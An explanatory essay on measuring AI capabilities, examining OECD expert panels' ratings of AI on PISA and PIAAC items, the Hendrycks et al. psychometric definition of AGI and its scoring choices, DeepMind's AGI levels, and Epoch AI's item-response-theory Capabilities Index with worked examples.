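In September 2022, the experts rated the same tasks with a method closer to the OECD's current scales. For each task, they received a list of relevant abilities and placed AI at one of three described levels on each. The OECD had taken the abilities from the McKinsey Global Institute's list of 18, hoping that general abilities would be easier to rate than unfamiliar jobs. But the experts found the categories unclear and the levels ambiguous, especially those that referred to human performance.

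Raters can therefore understand a level differently even when it has a written description. The OECD's 2025 scales have much fuller descriptions, so they may work better, but nobody outside the OECD can check this without the votes.

### Do more experts help?

If individual experts make random mistakes, a larger panel should give a better answer, because the mistakes will partly cancel out. The OECD tested this in 2022 with 20 science questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. Twelve experts from its core group rated the questions and discussed them as usual. The OECD then contacted 189 other people, of whom 63 showed interest and 33 completed the survey, each working alone.

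More than half of the experienced researchers to whom the OECD offered EUR 800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five when it offered only co-authorship of a report.

The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities with education tests* reports that the two panels produced broadly similar ratings. On easy questions, the core experts had 78% confidence in AI and the recruits had 73%. The figures were 62% and 53% on medium questions, and 56% and 45% on hard ones. The OECD decided that the larger panel didn't add enough to justify its cost, and went back to small groups of experts it already knew.

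That was a reasonable decision about money, but the experiment is weaker evidence that small panels are accurate. The core experts were more optimistic than the recruits at every level of difficulty, by as much as 11 points on the hard questions. The recruits were also not a separate sample of the field. Fifteen of the 33 were graduate students, and the core experts had recommended 13 of the other 18. People who know each other's work may well have read the same papers and made the same mistakes.

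Shared mistakes limit how much a larger panel can help. Suppose each expert's error has a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$. If $n$ experts take part, the error in their average rating has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the experts' errors are uncorrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and a panel of ten has one-tenth of the error variance of a single expert. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the other nine experts reduce the error variance by only 18%, and even thousands more could not reduce it by more than 20%.

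The difference between reliability and validity matters even more when the raters are AI models, which developers often use to grade other AI systems. Copies of the same model have the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same errors. If the model gives long answers too much credit, every copy will too, and their ratings may agree almost perfectly without being valid. Using models from several companies may reduce the problem, but those models have often learned from much of the same text.

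Testing whether the raters are accurate requires comparing their ratings with evidence from outside the panel. If they rated a computer program, for example, this might mean running it to see if it works.

### Comparing the experts with a real AI model

In 2023, the OECD commissioned AI researchers to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on PISA questions, which let it compare the experts' ratings with the model's results on 16 of the 20 science questions. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in March 2022, before the experts gave their ratings, so the comparison tests their knowledge of existing AI rather than their ability to forecast.

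GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly. In the table, a predicted success is a question for which the experts' average confidence was above 50%.

| | GPT-3.5 succeeded | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts predicted success | 11 | 2 |
| Experts predicted failure | 1 | 2 |

The experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions (81%). Their average ratings on the three they got wrong were fairly close to 50%, at 47%, 55% and 62%. The OECD took this as a sign that experts can judge current AI correctly even though they are often uncertain.

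That conclusion is too strong for 16 questions. Predicting success every time would have been correct for 12 of them. After correcting for chance, the agreement between the experts' predictions and the results is a kappa of about 0.45. The experts identified two of the four questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so they had some useful knowledge, but one or two different answers from the model would have changed the result considerably.

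The experts rated an imagined system that developers had adapted to the test, but the researchers tested GPT-3.5, a general model. A better-adapted system might have solved the two questions on which the experts seemed too optimistic.

Science was also one of the easier subjects for the panel, because most of the questions were text. A similar comparison for numeracy would have been more useful, because it could have shown which of the two camps was closer to the truth. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that GPT-4 solved 40% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in March 2023, while students solved 51% on average. The PIAAC panel had put AI above the average adult in numeracy, at 66% against 57%, so its majority may have been too optimistic. But PISA and PIAAC are different tests, and the experts had again imagined a specially adapted system.

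### Direct tests can disagree too

Testing a model directly avoids some of the problems of expert judgement, but it doesn't always settle how capable the model is. The OECD has published two sets of results for the same mathematics test. *Putting AI to the test* gives 35% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. *ChatGPT and PISA*, an article by Schleicher, the head of the OECD's education directorate, gives 28% for March 2022 and 46% for March 2023.

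The reason for the difference isn't clear. Both sources date the later result to March 2023, so a difference in dates doesn't explain it. The science results are almost the same, with Schleicher giving 65% and 85% and the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* giving 66% and 84%. The researchers may have used different mathematics questions, marked the answers differently or given the models different instructions.

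The difference matters because it changes how much AI appears to have improved. From one model to the next, AI improved in mathematics by 5 points according to one set of figures and by 18 according to the other. A test result is easy to check only if the testers publish the questions, the model's exact version, the instructions and the marking rules.

### The forecast for 2026

In 2021, most experts on the panel also expected AI to be able to answer every PIAAC question in literacy and numeracy by 2026. The four specialists made the same prediction for numeracy.

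Three experts in the earlier study had made more cautious predictions for 2026. They expected AI to answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. The numeracy forecast was lower than the score the full panel gave AI in 2016, because the three forecasters, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, happened to be the panel's strongest sceptics about numeracy. A different group of three would probably have made a very different forecast.

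No one seems to have published a test of a recent AI model on the same 113 questions, so we can't easily tell whether the 2021 forecast was exactly right. Given how well AI now handles mathematics, text and images, the forecast was probably close, and certainly closer than the forecast of 40%. *PISA-Bench* (2025) is a partial substitute that tests models that process both text and images on 122 PISA questions, with translations into five languages. It could show how well current models handle the kinds of charts and pictures that divided the experts, but not whether AI can answer every question in PIAAC.

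### Expert judgement or a formula?

By 2023 the OECD had decided to rely less on asking experts about individual test questions. Baret and colleagues explain that the work was expensive and that the experts never reached adequate agreement in their ratings. The experts also kept citing benchmark results to justify their answers, so it seemed simpler to use those results directly and ask experts to select and interpret them.

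Psychologists have studied a similar choice, between expert judgment and statistical formulas, for decades. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which both were used to predict the same outcomes, such as whether a student would succeed in training or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

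Later research supported Meehl. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly better in 63 studies, experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the rest.

A formula has the advantage of treating the same evidence the same way every time. Its interpretation of the task can't change between ratings, as Rus's did. But a formula can't account for anything its designers left out. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict that he'll go again this week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg would predict otherwise. Similarly, an AI expert might know that a model saw a benchmark's answers during training, and would discount its score.

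In all of these studies, the researchers could eventually find out what happened, such as whether a student passed or a prisoner reoffended. They could then score the experts and the formula against the same facts, and use earlier cases to decide how much weight the formula should give each piece of evidence.

Some predictions about AI can be checked, such as whether a model will pass a particular test or complete a particular job. For these, the psychological research is a good reason to try a formula and to expect it to do at least as well as a panel. But if a panel rates AI's creativity at level 3 and a formula gives level 4, there is no way to check which is right unless someone first specifies what a level 4 system should be able to do and how to test it.

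## Does a definition of AGI based on human psychometrics remove the need for judgement?

One way to make a capability level checkable is to list in advance what a system must do to reach it. In *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), 33 researchers tried this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. They used psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, to build a scale from 0% to 100%, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Their list of abilities draws on a century of statistics about human test results, but they chose the tests, pass marks and weights themselves, so the score still depends heavily on judgement.

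### Ten abilities, ten points each

"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as AI that can at least match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide which abilities this includes, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that underlies most major intelligence tests.

Psychologists developed CHC theory by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will probably do well on another. A statistical technique called factor analysis uses these correlations to group tests that seem to draw on the same ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze at the bottom.

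Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into a list of ten and made each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
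| Working memory | Holding and changing information briefly | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
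| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Hendrycks and colleagues had entered 5 points for working memory in the summary table, but the detailed scores in that version add up to 4. The later version has the same detailed scores but enters 4 points, for a total of 57%, so the change looks like a corrected sum rather than a new test result.

The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, one of the 33, has since written that newer models make him more confident in his forecast of a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, but his note gives no new score.

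### How a pattern puzzle becomes two points

The definition divides each ability's points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points: 4 for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation.

Induction means finding the rule behind a pattern. The paper tests it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out which shape is missing from a grid. Two sets of these puzzles are kept private, which helps keep the answers out of AI training data but also stops outsiders from checking the questions.

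The authors give the AI each set in pictures and again in words. They average its percentile among human test-takers over the two sets, then convert the average into points separately for pictures and words:

- below the 50th percentile: 0 points
- from the 50th to just below the 90th: 1 point
- at the 90th or above: 2 points

GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that leading models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures, but better than most when given them as text. GPT-5 therefore probably got 0 for pictures and 2 for words. Testing induction only in words, still for 4 points, would have raised its total score to 59%.

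Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the models had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. They cite an engineer who enlarged puzzles from ARC-AGI, a similar test, without changing their logic, and found that models did much worse. If they are right, GPT-5 lost points for poor vision under reasoning as well as under visual processing.

The other four skills rely on existing tests. For deduction, a system needs 86% on the benchmark LogiQA 2.0, which the authors describe as human level. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, requires human-level scores on two benchmarks, and planning requires 90% on two more. For adaptation, the system must make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which it has to infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 got 7 points in all, with full marks on everything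 except adaptation.

### The pass marks

Many of the tests are all-or-nothing, so a system can improve a great deal without gaining a point. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, for example, it must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of one of these, the spatial reasoning benchmark SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024, GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, and people averaged 88.9%. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 earns no points on the AGI scale.

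A system gets 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, but only if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in the benchmark SimpleQA. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%. A model that hallucinated on 6% would be far more trustworthy but would still get 0. For perception, a system gets 2 points if it is proficient at one of five tasks, such as captioning images, and 4 points if it is proficient at all five. A system proficient at four tasks therefore still gets only 2.

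The human standard also changes from test to test. For speed, a system only has to match the average well-educated adult. For full marks in induction, it must reach the 90th percentile. In science, it needs the top grade in two Advanced Placement subjects, whose exams American students take at the end of high school. The authors note that this grade often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among test-takers. For full marks in algebra, a system must solve competition problems.

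A typical well-educated adult would therefore score well below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, not merely someone with a degree. That target is defensible but harder to reach than their one-sentence definition of AGI suggests.

### Who does the grading?

According to Khoja and Hiscott, the authors tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 themselves, partly with internal tests at the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and several of the other authors work. Published benchmarks and exams cover much of knowledge, reading, mathematics, reasoning and vision. For other abilities, the authors mostly give examples of suitable tasks.

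The psychometric definition of AGI specifies no benchmark for long-term memory storage. In one of its example tests, an AI is given a 3,000-word story and asked about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In auditory processing, 2 points depend on whether an AI's voice sounds natural and 1 on whether it can hold a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions. A grader has to decide whether the AI passes.

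The authors accept this, writing that different people could produce their own estimates of the score and that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They define AGI by tasks rather than fixed datasets so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a pass on a benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, because a model may have memorised the answers or struggle with slightly different questions.

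This flexibility should help the definition outlast any particular benchmark, but scores from different graders or different years may not be comparable. For example, a model that scores 70% on newer tests could be better than GPT-5 by more or less than 13 points.

The paper reports neither a margin of error nor any measure of agreement between graders. Another team following the same instructions might have arrived at 52% or 62% instead of 57%. The OECD's computer scientists disagreed widely even when they rated specific test questions, so having two teams grade the same model independently would be useful.

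### What the statistics can't decide

Correlations between human test scores support the division of intelligence into broad abilities, although psychologists still argue about parts of CHC theory. These correlations don't show that each ability should be worth 10 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight abilities equally because they want to reward breadth and don't know which abilities matter most in AI. On-the-spot reasoning might deserve a higher weight because it strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the correlation may not hold for AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

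Equal weights are sensible when nobody knows the right ones, but they make the total score depend on how the abilities are divided. The definition's general knowledge category combines two broad abilities from CHC theory, and its speed category combines at least two. If general knowledge had been split into two categories and GPT-5 had done equally well on both, its total would have been 60%. If speed had been split instead, the total would have been about 55%.

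### Do AI systems have the same abilities as people?

CHC theory describes how test scores vary among people, and AI systems may vary in other ways. Kearns describes a test of this by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who expected language models' benchmark results to group into CHC abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. They found instead that a statistical model with two factors fitted the results acceptably. Language models that did well on one test also tended to do well on the rest, and this general factor explained 66% of the variation.

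Later studies found an even stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 language models on ten benchmarks and finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% across a core set of five benchmarks.

The second pattern in that study, which explains another 7%, doesn't resemble CHC theory. It groups GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a programming benchmark, and groups MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, with a test of graduate-level science. CHC theory would suggest that the two mathematics tests belong together. But this pattern is only a hint, because it is too weak to meet the usual threshold for a separate factor.

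These studies don't prove that AI has just one ability. Their benchmarks are mostly written tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. They leave out long-term memory storage and hearing, where GPT-5 scored very differently than it did in mathematics. The general advantage of larger models could also hide real differences between abilities. Researchers would need to run something like the full set of AGI tests on many models to see whether the ten abilities are distinct.

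Until someone does, the ten abilities are best understood as a checklist of what people can do, which doesn't require AI to have the same structure as human intelligence. But a test that works well for people may reveal less about AI. A person who is good at Raven's puzzles will probably cope well with other unfamiliar problems, but researchers would have to show separately that this is true of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues are careful to treat the puzzles as a measure of inductive reasoning rather than overall intelligence.

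### Nine full marks and a zero

An AI system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage would get an AGI score of 90%, although it couldn't remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves and compare the result to amnesia.

A simple average, or arithmetic mean, lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean does so much less, because it multiplies the scores instead of adding them. If $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the ten scores, the two means are

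$$A = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{10}}{10} \qquad G = \left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_{10}\right)^{1/10}$$

A single zero makes the whole product zero. The table shows the result for a system with full marks on nine abilities.

| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

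The missing ability barely lowers the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean is too sensitive to it. If a system went from remembering nothing to remembering almost nothing, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 63%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. Both means belong to a family with the formula

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

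When $p$ is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and below 0, weak abilities lower the result even more. Fourati averages the result over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. Using the scores from the early version of the paper, GPT-5 gets 24% instead of 58%, and GPT-4 gets 7% instead of 27%.

Fourati argues that abilities depend on each other, so the weakest can limit the whole system. This is plausible for long-term memory, since an assistant that forgets each day's work would struggle with a project that takes months. It is less plausible for musical judgement, which most office work doesn't require. A formula that treats all ten abilities as potential bottlenecks can't account for this difference.

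The figure of 24% also depends on a technical choice. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean, half of the calculation, 0%. Fourati therefore replaces the zero with one-millionth of full marks, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% of full marks instead, the geometric mean would have been 39% and the final score about 36%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to say which of these numbers is right.

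Fourati offers some outside evidence for the lower score of 24% over the higher score of 58%. GPT-5 solved about 10% to 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, depending on the model version, which is closer to the lower score. But the percentage of puzzles solved is a different quantity from the percentage of the way to AGI, and a benchmark with easier puzzles would have supported the higher score.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide their simple sum for convenience, warn that it could be misleading, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside it. The sum is also easy to follow, since anyone can see where GPT-5 lost its 43 points. They define AGI as a score of 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks on every ability, whichever mean is used. The choice of formula therefore doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, but it greatly affects how close a system appears to be.

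### Google DeepMind's levels and cognitive profiles

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed a scale for AGI in 2023 that used named levels instead of a percentage. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists the six levels as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. The researchers rate narrow systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones.

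Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that, on the DeepMind researchers' scale, competent AGI must match the 50th percentile of skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and expert AGI must match the 90th. In a 2025 update, the researchers still placed AI at the emerging level, the lowest above No AI. AI was therefore rated in the same year as more than halfway to AGI on one scale and at the first step on another.

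Percentiles still require someone to choose the tasks and find people to compare with. A second DeepMind team, which includes Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author of the levels, has since proposed a way to do this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper criticises earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

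They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tasks would be private, and an independent organisation would check them and the results. For each of ten mental faculties, they would then report what percentage of people each system outperforms.

They would also report how uncertain each result is. A system may give different answers to the same question, and a test may have too few kinds of task or may not measure the faculty it is supposed to. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 lack checks for these problems.

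The DeepMind team avoids the problem of averaging across abilities because it doesn't calculate a total. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the others.

The choice of faculties still takes judgement. Burnell and colleagues base theirs on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science rather than on correlations between test scores alone, and they call the list a starting point. Five of their ten faculties (attention, learning, metacognition, social cognition and executive functions such as planning) are not separate categories for Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. Removing speed from the Hendrycks scale would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%.

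The two teams also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools when they test long-term memory, to measure what the AI itself can retain. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this can blur the results, since a system that looks up a historical date online isn't showing that it remembers the date. An assistant that keeps notes on past conversations might therefore do well on the second team's memory tests and score zero on the first team's.

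Burnell and colleagues have so far illustrated their profiles only with hypothetical systems, and they say that several faculties, including attention and learning, lack good tests. Even with those tests, someone would have to combine many task results into one score for each faculty. The team suggests that a simple average would do, but that an item response theory model could be more robust and informative.

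## How does item response theory turn benchmark scores into one number?

Epoch AI uses item response theory (IRT) to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the capabilities of AI systems and the difficulties of benchmarks on the same scale. A computer program searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the systems' actual scores. In November 2026 the top system was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 174. That number is meaningful only when compared with other systems' numbers, because Epoch AI chose the scale's zero and unit for convenience.

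### Comparing systems that took different tests

AI systems from different years rarely have useful scores on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems all score near the maximum. Researchers then move to harder tests, where older systems score close to zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor GPT, but both would get 0% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics.

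Averaging each system's scores ignores how hard each benchmark is. A system that gets 50% on research mathematics is probably better than one that gets 90% on school arithmetic, but its average is lower.

Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different tests. With item response theory, a mediocre score on a hard test can count for more than a good score on an easy one.

### The formula

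Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts the score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

- $C_m$ is the system's capability, which is its ECI value.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

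When a system's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the part in brackets is 0 and the predicted score is 50%. The predicted score is higher for a more capable system and lower for a less capable one. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills uses 67% instead of 50% as the point where ability matches difficulty.

The curve is S-shaped because it flattens out at both ends, where scores approach the limits of 0% and 100%. In the middle, the score rises roughly in proportion to capability. Real benchmarks can have a narrower range. Guessing gives a score of about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in an answer key may keep the highest possible score below 100%.

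### A worked example

In an invented example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. The easier one has a difficulty of 130 and the harder one 150. System A has a capability of 140.

On the easier benchmark, A is 10 points above the difficulty. Multiplying by the slope gives 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so A should score 73%. On the harder benchmark, A is 10 points below the difficulty, so it should score $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%.

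System B took only the harder benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability must equal that benchmark's difficulty, 150. That is 20 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty, so the formula predicts that B would score $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, on the easier benchmark.

System A scored 73% and 27% on its two tests, and system B scored 50% on its only test, so both average 50%. But IRT puts B ten points ahead because B got its 50% on the harder test.

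Rearranging the formula shows what a point on the scale means. If $p$ is the predicted score, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. With a slope of 0.1, every 10 points of capability multiply the odds by about 2.7. The odds are 1 to 1 (50%) when capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 2.7 to 1 (73%) when it is 10 points higher, and 7.4 to 1 (88%) when it is 20 points higher. A 10-point gain has this effect anywhere on the scale, so Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index.

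### Steep and shallow benchmarks

The slope matters as much as the difficulty. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
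| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

According to Ho and colleagues, the slope depends on how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because systems go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a short stretch of the scale. A mix of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler slope.

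A steep benchmark gives a more precise measurement, but for fewer systems. Near the difficulty of 145.4, each extra ECI point adds about 5 percentage points to the expected ARC-AGI score and 2 to the expected WeirdML score. If luck raises a system's score by 5 percentage points, its estimated capability will be about 1 point too high if based on ARC-AGI alone and 2.5 points too high if based on WeirdML alone. But a system at 170 should get over 99% on ARC-AGI, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a system at 180.

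The slope also determines how soon a benchmark saturates. The best systems have recently gained about 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, they would go from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI in about a year and a half, and on WeirdML in about four years.

### Why systems have to share tests

In the worked example, only A took both tests, so B's place relative to the easier benchmark depended on A's scores. With a slope of 0.1, A's scores of 73% and 27% mean that the benchmarks are 20 points apart in difficulty. Without A, nobody could have used B's 50% to estimate how B would do on the easier test.

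Suppose one group of systems took only school tests and another took only research tests. If a statistician added 50 points to the capability of every system in the second group and to the difficulty of every research test, every predicted score would stay the same. The model would therefore fit the scores equally well whether the second group was far ahead or far behind. Some systems have to take both kinds of test to put the two groups on the same scale.

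Two systems can be connected indirectly. One from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but each may share tests with systems released in 2024 and 2025. The comparison then depends on every link in between, so errors can accumulate.

Ho and colleagues excluded systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. That is fewer than one in five of the 6,802 scores they would have had if every system had been tested on every benchmark.

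Epoch AI's current rule is stricter and requires a system to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve contain little information. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, a system at 170 should get 98.2% and one at 190 should get 99.8%. One or two badly worded questions could hide that 1.6-point difference.

The same problem affects the estimated difficulty of new benchmarks. When even the best systems get almost nothing right, it is unclear whether a benchmark is hard or extremely hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

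### A scale without a natural zero or unit

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change its predictions. Doubling them all and halving every slope wouldn't change the predictions either. The scores alone therefore can't determine where the scale's zero is or how large a point should be.

As with temperature, the scale can be set by assigning numbers to any two fixed points. Anders Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI uses two AI systems, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (originally the version with medium reasoning effort) at 150, which determines every other value. Ho and colleagues instead fixed the scale with a benchmark, giving the commonsense test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6.

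An ECI of 150 is therefore a point on a scale with no maximum, like a temperature. The scale also has no built-in point for human ability or for any of an expert panel's levels, so someone has to add those separately.

### Fitting the numbers

The benchmark scores are the only data. From these scores, the program in the paper by Ho and colleagues had to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. That is 255 unknown numbers, or 253 after fixing the scale.

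A program fits the model by least squares. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so it first predicts 50% for every score. It then adjusts these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. The program usually finishes in a few seconds.

Real scores never fit the model perfectly, so the fitted capability is a compromise between them. Suppose a third system, C, scores 73% on the easier of the two invented benchmarks and 50% on the harder one. The first score alone would imply a capability of 140, and the second 150. With the difficulties and slopes held fixed and no penalty, least squares puts C at about 147.5, where the predicted scores are 85% and 44%. The result is closer to 150 because the harder benchmark's curve is steeper in that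 range, so a given change in capability changes the predicted score more on that benchmark. Readers could not tell from C's published value that its two results disagreed.

Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of possible values and uses the scores to narrow it. For capabilities and difficulties, the starting range is very wide, and every value is treated as equally likely. The method then produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in which values that fit the scores better appear more often. Each set is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 130 and GPT-5's is 150. A system's ECI is its average capability across all the sets.

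The two methods also treat errors differently. In least squares, an error of 5 percentage points counts the same on every benchmark and at every point on the curve. The Bayesian version estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so an erratic test has less influence. It also assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they would vary by 6 points at 90% and by 2 points at 99%. A score of 94% when 99% was expected is therefore stronger evidence of a real weakness than a score of 45% when 50% was expected.

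Neither method uses release dates, developers' names or the amount of computing power that went into a system. If the formula assumed that newer systems were better, that assumption would account for part of any upward trend in the results.

### How much uncertainty surrounds a value?

The error bars that Ho and colleagues published show how far the estimates can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse. They measure sensitivity and don't give a range with a known probability of containing the right answer.

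The Bayesian method provides such a range directly. Its 90% credible interval covers the middle 90% of the values the program produced for a system. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90% chance of being inside that interval.

In a trend analysis that used data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI calculated its 90% intervals by bootstrapping, which here meant recalculating the index 500 times on randomly resampled data. The table shows some of the results.

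| System | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B | April 2023 | 54 | 33–72 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | None (fixed) |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 144 | 141–158 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | None (fixed) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150 | 149–151 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

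The two fixed systems have no interval because Epoch AI defines their values, though their capabilities aren't known perfectly. The other intervals describe uncertainty about a system's position relative to those two, which helps explain why GPT-5.1, a model closely related to GPT-5, has such a narrow one.

The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the index is a poor basis for ranking one above the other. Qwen3-Max's interval extends 14 points above its index value and only 3 below, which suggests that the model's position depends heavily on a few scores.

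All of these intervals depend on the assumption that one number can describe a system's capability. If that assumption is wrong, the real uncertainty is larger.

### The pace of progress

Because the index can link systems from different years, it can show how fast the best ones are improving. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, which scored 2.65.

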